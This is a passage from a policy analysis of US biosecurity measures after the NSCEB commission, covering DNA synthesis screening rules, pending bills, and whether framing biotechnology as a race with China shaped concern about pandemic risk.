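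It is plausible, but not established, that the commission influenced the order and the action plan. NSCEB counts nine of its recommendations in White House executive actions, and the timing and emphasis on enforcement are consistent with its influence. But the Biden administration had already required screening for federally funded research, and many biosecurity groups were asking for stronger rules.

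The policy on gain-of-function research followed in July 2026. It stops federal funding for dangerous projects at home and for certain research abroad. A team with a federal grant may still use an AI model to design a more transmissible virus on a computer, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". The policy applies if the team proposes to build the virus. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

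This line is easy to administer, and it protects the large amount of harmless modeling done for vaccines and drugs. But it leaves a gap, because a design that one team never builds could still help someone else who obtains the file, and screening DNA orders is one of the few ways to catch that person.

### What the Senate biosecurity bill would do

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Senate, 2026) on January 29, 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to customers in the United States, and for makers and resellers of the machines that produce it.

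Sellers would have to check orders against a government list of dangerous sequences and verify who their customers are. They would also send information about suspect orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy. The system is meant to catch split orders, in which someone buys harmless-looking pieces from several companies and joins them later. The Commerce Department would have to give priority to sequences that could create a pandemic pathogen.

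The department would audit sellers and test them at random intervals with disguised dangerous orders. A seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years. The bill's protections for industry include faster review for universities with a good record and exemptions for clearly harmless products.

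NIST would set technical standards and work on models that predict what a sequence does, which could help catch AI-designed proteins that don't match any sequence on a list. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute describes a study led by Microsoft researchers in which AI-designed variants got past the screening software that DNA companies use. After developers improved the software, it missed about 3 percent of the problematic sequences.

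Recommendation 4.4a was much broader than screening, and the bill covers the five jobs of the commission's proposed entity unevenly.

| Job in the final report | What S. 3741 provides |
|---|---|
| Find risks | Random tests of sellers, a NIST "sandbox" for trying out biosecurity tools and forms of governance, and a review of gaps in oversight |
| Pay for better safeguards | Research at NIST on predicting function from sequence, but no dedicated fund |
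| Spread good practice | Standards and technical help for screening |
| Make and enforce rules | Binding rules on screening, but no licenses for high-containment laboratories and no changes to the Select Agent Program |
| Work with other countries | Nothing direct, though foreign companies that sell to Americans would have to comply |

The bill would not create the entity. It would give the White House science office 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and write a plan to improve it. The office would then tell Congress whether a new entity is necessary, and start on whatever it could do under existing law. The sponsors describe screening as a stopgap while this work goes on. The bill would enact the most developed part of recommendation 4.4a and postpone the rest. Neither the bill nor the final report would require anyone to test AI models.

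The text lists the commission, the Government Accountability Office and several administrations among those that had already found gaps in federal oversight. It also gives the job to the Department of Commerce, as the commissioners had suggested. This is good evidence that the sponsors used the commission's work, though they clearly had other sources too.

### Supporters, objections and a September hearing

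NTI, Google DeepMind and DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, have endorsed the bill. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. They have a commercial interest in it because they already pay for screening.

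That interest also prompts the main objection. If the largest companies help write the rules, they may get requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford, a problem known as regulatory capture. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists capture among the policy's risks, along with gridlock in Congress and rules that fail to keep up with technology. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, counter that uniform standards would make capture less likely. They cite a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Free screening software already exists, which should keep costs down for small sellers, though someone still has to investigate the orders it flags. The benefit figure is less certain because it depends on guesses about how often attacks would happen and how many screening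 would stop.

Named opponents are harder to find than supporters, so lack of attention may be a bigger obstacle than resistance. Klobuchar was still the bill's only cosponsor in April 2026, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill also competes with other legislation. The appendix on biosecurity and AI legislation in Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues' *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report, runs to about 15 pages. A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31. A more modest bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would support screening through technical standards from NIST. House leaders scheduled it for a vote in the week of July 20.

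One of that bill's sponsors, Representative Rich McCormick, chairs the House Science Committee's investigations subcommittee. On September 16, 2026, the subcommittee held a hearing called "Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race." Beforehand, McCormick and Brian Babin, the full committee's chairman, had written to ask the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation what they were doing to advance American biotechnology and protect it from security risks, according to the committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. Legis1 reported that the committee also wanted to know whether agencies had carried out the commission's recommendations and what further powers they needed.

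The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* lists three witnesses: Franz, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. Franz and Gronvall have both publicly supported screening but differ on how much to expect from it. Franz has argued for extending it to every seller, and thinks this would help American companies because foreign ones would have to meet the same standard or lose access to the largest market. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. These positions are compatible in principle but compete for money and legislators' attention. Legislators had little time left for either, and members of the House's biotechnology caucus said before the hearing that they would not push new legislation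 in 2026.

### The November screening policy

The White House issued its replacement for the 2024 framework on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system than the 2024 one, which relied largely on sellers vouching for themselves. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has checked. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that such software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

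Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

If a start-up with no federal money orders a gene from a small company whose customers are all private, the November policy binds neither of them. S. 3741 would require the seller to screen the order and check the customer. If the buyer were instead a university laboratory with a federal grant, both the policy and the bill would apply. A seller with only foreign customers would fall outside the Senate bill as well, and NTI wants Congress to close that gap when it merges the Senate and House bills.

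*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes scientists' reactions to the policy, which were favorable but guarded. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker could order pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them. Gronvall noted that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that a dangerous pathogen can be made without ordering synthetic DNA.

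Esvelt's concern has grown more serious because joining short pieces is becoming easier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that new assembly methods have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless developers update them. The three work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. They still regard the policy as a major step, and by 2030 they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if they succeed, a determined buyer could find a seller that does not screen.

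The policy is close to what the commissioners wanted for screening, with enforcement, testing and a central role for NIST. But a later president can revoke it, as with President Biden's order on AI. The commission may have helped build support for the policy, but it came directly from the May 2025 order.

A law would last longer and cover private buyers, but the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. The commission expires on December 31, 2026. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress, where sponsors will have to reintroduce the screening bills.

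### Status of the main measures

| Measure | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FY2025 NDAA: roadmap and AI-biology sandbox | Promotes biotechnology | Law since December 2024 |
| FY2025 NDAA: intelligence assessment and threat strategy | Informs policy on China and reduces risk | Law since December 2024 |
| FY2026 NDAA: Defense Department biotechnology provisions | Promotes biotechnology | Law since December 2025 |
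| BIOSECURE Act, part of the FY2026 NDAA | Restricts China | Law since December 2025, taking effect in stages |
| FY2027 NDAA: biotechnology provisions | Promotes biotechnology | House bill passed in July 2026; no final act as of November |
| National Biotechnology Initiative Act | Promotes biotechnology | Introduced in April 2025, not passed |
| Web of Biological Data Act | Promotes biotechnology | Introduced in June 2026, not passed |
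| National Science Foundation cloud laboratories | Promotes biotechnology | $400 million announced in summer 2026 |
| Executive order on biological research | Reduces risk | Signed in May 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, biosecurity passages | Reduces risk | Published in July 2025, not binding on companies |
| Policy on gain-of-function research | Reduces risk | Issued in July 2026 |
| National screening policy for synthetic DNA | Reduces risk | Issued in November 2026, in full effect from October 2027 |
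| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Reduces risk | Introduced in January 2026, not passed |
| House bill on DNA synthesis security (H.R. 10197) | Reduces risk | In committee since August 2026 |

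## Whether competition with China sharpened or softened concern about catastrophe

Congress acted faster on the commission's proposals about military biotechnology and Chinese suppliers than on its biosecurity plan. One possible reason is that the commissioners presented biotechnology as a race with China. This may have drawn more attention to biological dangers than a public health argument would have, but it may also have directed that attention toward a rival government and away from accidents, terrorists and AI models.

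The final report contains evidence for both views. The commissioners proposed a large biosecurity budget and strict rules for laboratories and DNA sellers. But they attributed almost every disaster they imagined to a foreign adversary, and did not recommend testing general AI models for biological risk.

### What would count as evidence

Talk of China "sharpened" concern if it led officials to take catastrophic biological risk more seriously, and "softened" concern if it had the opposite effect. Five kinds of evidence are relevant.

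| Evidence | Sharper concern | Softer concern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | More legislators work on catastrophic biological risk | They work on China's industry instead |
| Kind of threat | Accidents, terrorists and misuse of AI appear beside hostile states | Nearly every danger comes from a rival government |
| Money | Safety gets a substantial share of new spending | Safety gets a token share |
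| Binding rules | Commissioners propose rules that someone enforces | They treat rules mainly as obstacles |
| Cooperation | Rivals work together on dangers they share | Officials treat contact itself as a risk |

No one can know what the same commissioners would have written if the United States were not competing with China. The best available comparisons are the law that created the commission, the commission's earlier papers, and other groups' reports on the same subject. None of these isolates the effect of that competition, because AI and American politics both changed a great deal between 2021 and 2026.

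### Counting the recommendations and the money

NSCEB lists the five-year cost of each recommendation at the end of its final report. The table below sorts all 49 recommendations by how closely they relate to preventing accidents and misuse.

| Connection to safety and security | Recommendations | Number | Cost | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 4.4a (biosafety and biosecurity) | 1 | $1.04 billion | 6.9% |
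| Part of the purpose | 3.1a (military ethics), 5.1c (scientific advice for Congress), 6.2a (international norms) | 3 | $123 million | 0.8% |
| Possible help against hostile use | 2.4a (critical infrastructure), 3.3c (wargames), 3.3d (intelligence) | 3 | $400 million | 2.6% |
| Little or none | All others | 42 | $13.58 billion | 89.7% |

Recommendation 5.1c is in the second row because its details include a standing congressional commission on responsibility and ethics in innovation. Export controls and the ban on Chinese suppliers are security measures in the ordinary sense, but they are in the last row because they protect supply chains and a technological lead and would do little to prevent a pandemic.

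Biosecurity looks marginal when measured by the number of recommendations, but much less so when measured by cost. Recommendation 4.4a is the fourth most expensive of the 49, after the $5 billion research challenge, the Centers for Biotechnology and a fund for start-ups. It would cost about 12 times the $85 million the commissioners budgeted for slowing China down. Its share of the total is well above the 1 to 2 percent that NTI later requested, though the money would have to pay for inspections and enforcement as well as innovation.

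Even so, the commissioners wanted to spend almost five times as much on making biology predictable to engineer as on preventing harm from it. They did not divide the $1.04 billion among the new entity's five jobs, so the share for enforcement is unknown.

A recommendation's budget is sometimes a poor guide to its importance. Sixteen have a budget of zero, including the military ethics principles, which never needed much money, and the supplier ban, which became law in a broader form.

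### Who causes the disasters

The executive summary, introduction and biosecurity section describe eight distinct futures that the commissioners fear. Some appear more than once, and another reader might group them a little differently.

| Feared future | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Beijing cuts off a cancer drug during a crisis over Taiwan | China |
| Soldiers with edited genes and brain implants overwhelm American forces | China, or adversaries in general |
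| China is first to extend human life dramatically or improve cognition | China |
| Beijing uses the DNA of dissidents abroad to find and punish their families | China |
| An enemy withholds basic medicines in a war | Adversaries, with China named as the supplier |
| Microbes weaken roads, buildings and bridges | Unnamed enemies |
| A modified plant disease ruins American crops | Unnamed adversaries |
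| Someone releases lethal engineered pathogens that nobody can trace | An unnamed adversary, possibly not a state |

Five of the eight name China. Only the last could plausibly be a catastrophic biological risk, meaning mass death across many countries. It is also the only one where the commissioners allow for a private group, introducing it with a warning about bad actors, "whether state or nonstate".

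Where AI appears in the eight scenarios, it makes an enemy stronger. The commissioners imagine enhanced soldiers whose minds are fused with AI, and suggest that biotechnology "supercharged by AI" could help enemies cause the kind of damage to bridges that the commission describes. None of the scenarios is an accident, and in none does an AI system cause harm by itself or help a novice.

The biosecurity section covers administrative burdens more than pandemics. It explains how moratoria and repeated inspections burden researchers, but it describes no disasters and gives no example of an attack or laboratory leak that better rules would prevent.

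The commissioners also turn some general problems into evidence against China. In 2018 a Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited babies and later went to prison briefly. The commissioners call the scientist "ostensibly rogue" and mention the case while arguing that the Chinese Communist Party will weaponize biotechnology. A report about biosafety might instead use the case to show what can happen when an ambitious researcher escapes oversight, which is possible in any country.

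The commission treats China's 2020 biosecurity law as a means of putting research and genetic data under state control. It may be right, since the law requires companies to share biosecurity data with a national information bank. But the commission does not consider whether the law might also make Chinese laboratories safer, which would matter to Americans because a pandemic can start anywhere.

The commissioners' proposed rules address a broader range of dangers than the stories they used to persuade readers. Licensing every high-containment laboratory would reduce accidents, and better screening of DNA orders would hinder terrorists as well as foreign governments.

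### The case that rivalry sharpened concern

The subject of China gave the commissioners an audience, because members of both parties agree that it is a serious competitor. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Sacks was criticizing the habit, but if the description is accurate, it also helps explain why someone worried about pandemics might want to invoke China.

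All 11 commissioners, including two Republican and two Democratic legislators, endorsed licensing for high-containment laboratories and enforcement of DNA screening, although Congress had asked for neither. Agreement on new regulation is hard to get in Washington, and shared worry about China probably helped the commissioners reach it.

The commissioners also gave people who care mainly about competition a reason to care about safety. They argue that sudden pauses waste researchers' time and money and erode public trust, and that the United States cannot risk them while China advances quickly. Better rules would make pauses less likely and give companies the confidence to innovate. The same argument applies to accidents, since a serious leak from an American laboratory could lead the public to demand a halt that lasts for years.

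The commission's record gives some evidence that talk of a race does not always crowd out safety. In their opening letter, the chair and vice chair write that a little over a year earlier they had thought the United States was still ahead, but that it is now falling behind in key areas. Over roughly the same period, the commission went from listing AI options that did not include DNA screening to demanding that screening be enforced.

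The commissioners could have reached the same position without competition with China, because biosecurity organizations and many DNA companies were already asking for common rules.

It is also unclear how much of the new attention reached biosecurity. Axios' *China is beating U.S. in biotech advances, report warns* (2025) opened with China's lead and the few years left to respond. Congress banned Chinese suppliers within nine months of the commission's report but has not passed the Senate's screening bill. Legislators who respond to mentions of China may choose the proposals most plainly about China.

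People who support a safety rule because it helps the United States stay ahead have a reason to drop it once it becomes expensive. They may also lose interest if relations with China improve, even though an engineered virus would be just as dangerous.

### The case that rivalry softened concern

The eight scenarios support the claim that the commissioners made danger look like something China does. In their defense, governments have run by far the largest biological weapons programs. The commissioners note that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987, which no terrorist group could match. But an engineered pandemic, unlike anthrax, spreads by itself. A small group or a careless laboratory could start one, and a government that did so would endanger its own people. For this risk, small groups and careless laboratories, which the commissioners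 mostly left out of their scenarios, may matter at least as much as China.

Treating biotechnology as a race with China also makes delay look like defeat. The commissioners describe two choices, to act swiftly or to do nothing and accept defeat. They omit the option of moving quickly in most of biotechnology and slowly in the few areas that could cause a pandemic, which is close to what the four biosecurity organizations had recommended.

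*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article, describes a wider pattern in which officials and AI companies use national security to argue against regulation. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The commissioners only partly fit this pattern, because they want regulators to exempt familiar biotechnology products from unnecessary rules but also want more enforcement for laboratories and DNA companies.

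The pattern fits AI models better, since the final report left out the staff's idea of an independent group to assess them. Rivalry with China may have contributed, because a commission trying to protect a national lead has more reason to favor DNA screening than model testing. A testing requirement would heavily burden leading American AI companies, whereas screening rules could also apply to foreign companies that sell DNA to Americans.

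No document shows that the commissioners reasoned this way, and they could have removed the proposal for reasons unrelated to China, such as wanting a unanimous report.

The clearest sign that competition softened concern about catastrophe is the lack of a plan for cooperation. The commissioners offer to work with China on biosafety "where prudent", but none of their 49 recommendations sets out how. Language may be part of the problem. The commissioners use both "safety" and "security", and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that "safety" implies a danger that countries share, while "security" implies an advantage that one of them wants to keep.

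The commissioners had grounds for caution, because a promise to share data does little good if a government breaks it in an emergency, as they accuse China of doing with COVID-19. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union then secretly built Biopreparat, a biological weapons program. Rivals can make agreements about biology, but they need a way to verify compliance, and the commissioners do not propose one.

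### How much the mandate explains

A defender of the commission could say that it had little choice. Congress emphasized competitiveness in its instructions, and the commission reported to the defense committees. A report mainly about pandemics would have looked like a failure to follow those instructions.

This explains the tone and most of the budget well. It is less convincing for particular omissions, because the commissioners went beyond their instructions whenever they considered it worthwhile. Congress had not named China, asked for licenses for private laboratories or mentioned green cards for foreign scientists, but the final report does all three. The commissioners could also have included a laboratory accident among their scenarios, or asked an agency to test AI models.

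The mandate also matters more to how much blame the commissioners deserve than to the report's effects. Whatever their reasons, they gave Congress a report that presents the dangers of biotechnology as coming mostly from abroad.

### What experiments show about rivalry and risk

Nobody appears to have tested whether hearing about a biotechnology race changes how much people worry about pandemics. The nearest experiment concerns AI and is several years old. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey in which researchers randomly assigned some Americans to read one of three short news articles:

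- In one, a national security official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- In the third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

All participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantage. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning did, reducing support for military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. Support for investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), which means many people saw no conflict between them.

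This suggests that one more message about racing does little harm to support for cooperation, and that a vivid account of the danger may do more. But the researchers had told all participants, including those who read no article, that analysts believed an arms race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show how people would have answered without any talk of a race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each additional round had a one-in-five chance of ending the game.

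The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk for that group (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing those earnings.

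The two researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

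If governments behave like these players, which is very uncertain, telling Congress that the country is losing could encourage risk-taking even among people who dislike risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had no group that played without a rival, so they could not measure the effect of competition itself. Their players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a country that neglects safety in its work with pathogens endangers everyone.

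The evidence on cooperation is better. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed a hypothetical research proposal to 1,249 current and former officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars. They randomly varied whether the American team's partners worked in Germany or China. All participants read that the research was unclassified and met peer-review standards.

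About 68 percent of respondents would fund the project with German partners without conditions, compared with 28 percent for the same project with Chinese partners. The gap was similar for biotechnology and the three other fields tested. About 60 percent would fund the Chinese project with conditions, and 13 percent would refuse. Among 7,154 scientists in the United States, 48 percent would support the German project unconditionally and 30 percent would do so for the Chinese project, which fewer than 5 percent would reject.

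Furnas and colleagues compared China with Germany, a close ally, but did not vary the rhetoric, so their study shows the effect of rivalry rather than of the commission's report. It still suggests that distrust usually makes scientists cooperate more cautiously rather than refuse altogether. Scientists were more likely to require that work with Chinese colleagues serve a common good, such as medical or climate research. Shared biosafety standards would probably meet that condition, so the commissioners may have had more room to propose joint work than they used.

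Other research suggests that telling people their country is in decline has drawbacks. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel survey experiments in both countries, and the results support the idea that citizens of a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation than those of a rising one. *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education* reports that asking Americans two survey questions about international competitiveness lowered their opinions of their local schools without making them more interested in spending. Schools are a distant comparison, but the finding suggests that fear of falling behind may not make people willing to pay for a remedy.

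Voters, at least, seem able to worry about both competition with China and catastrophe. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. But Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In a seven-country experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared policies with different features and, on average, favored safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

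Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and voters might feel differently about a rule that delayed a medicine. Still, the answers suggest that the commissioners could have asked for AI testing without losing public support. If rivalry with China softened concern, it probably did so more among officials than among voters.

### Reports that start from risk

Two groups published work in the summer of 2026 that covers many of the same topics but begins with biological danger. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to the panel's list of technology priorities. A month later, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues published a Harvard report on the convergence of biology and AI.

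| Subject | NSCEB, April 2025 | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | Harvard report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI models | No request for biological testing | Investment in secure testing before release | Mandatory tests before release for high-risk systems, then monitoring and incident reports |
| Cloud laboratories | A new network, with no checks on users | Screening and monitoring | Biosafety rules that depend on risk |
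| Biological data | Safeguards mainly for privacy and trade secrets | Curated datasets for defensive work | Access controls for high-risk data |
| Finding the source of an outbreak | No recommendation | New forensic tools, including ways to trace AI-generated sequences | A national capability, with a library of engineering signatures |
| China | A rival, and a partner "where prudent" | Not mentioned | A competitor, and a partner in talks on reducing risk |

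The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also uses the language of competition, subtitling its program "Winning the Race Against Biological Threats". The race is against the threats themselves, whatever their source, so accidents and natural outbreaks count as much as attacks. The panel points out that no federal rule requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release an AI model. It asks for investment in testing but does not explicitly call for such a rule.

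The Harvard report is the more useful comparison because it also takes competition with China seriously. It calls for faster clinical trials, more American drug manufacturing and an industrial policy modeled on the 2022 law that subsidized computer chips. It also calls for a federal framework for AI models that exceed set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. The framework would combine binding rules with rewards, such as tax credits and some protection from lawsuits for developers who submit to independent audits.

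Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a structured dialogue with China about the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to past talks on nuclear terrorism. This would give officials a specific agenda, whereas NSCEB offered a general principle. The proposal also shows that policymakers can worry about Chinese industry and still address AI models and shared dangers.

Some of the difference comes from timing. Participants at a 2026 workshop described by CGSR recalled that the combination of AI and biology had been a "boutique issue" two years earlier and was now "center stage". By 2026, authors could cite AI-designed proteins that evaded screening and trials with novices, neither of which the commissioners had. But timing cannot explain all of the difference, because the four biosecurity organizations had asked the commission for mandatory model tests in April 2024.

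Politics also mattered, because the national commission needed the agreement of four serving legislators. The Harvard group and the privately funded Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense did not, so they could ask for binding rules at little political risk. The national commission's plan for laboratories and DNA was narrower, but Congress was probably more likely to listen to it.

### Critics who feared too much government

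Some critics made the opposite complaint, that the commissioners exaggerated the danger or used it to justify too much state power. Richard Hanania and ChinaTalk had questioned parts of the race argument. Kyrylenko (2025) went further in *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State*, published in the conservative magazine *The New American*. Kyrylenko calls the final report's opening a "prophecy", describes the commission as full of national security insiders, and doubts that American leadership is the real aim of its $15 billion plan.

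Several recommendations give this worry some basis. The commissioners would give the government new powers over laboratories and DNA orders, and centralized access to biological data. They also condemn China for using genetic data to track Uyghurs, so they know how a government can misuse such data. Fear of a foreign rival has often helped governments gain powers that they later used at home.

The proposals are less sweeping than the phrase "biosecurity state" suggests. Licenses would apply only to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and most customers for synthetic DNA are companies and universities. The Web of Biological Data deserves closer scrutiny because it could eventually include human genomes from many sources, and the commissioners leave most of its safeguards to officials. Congress could address much of the objection by limiting police and intelligence use in the law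 that creates the Web.
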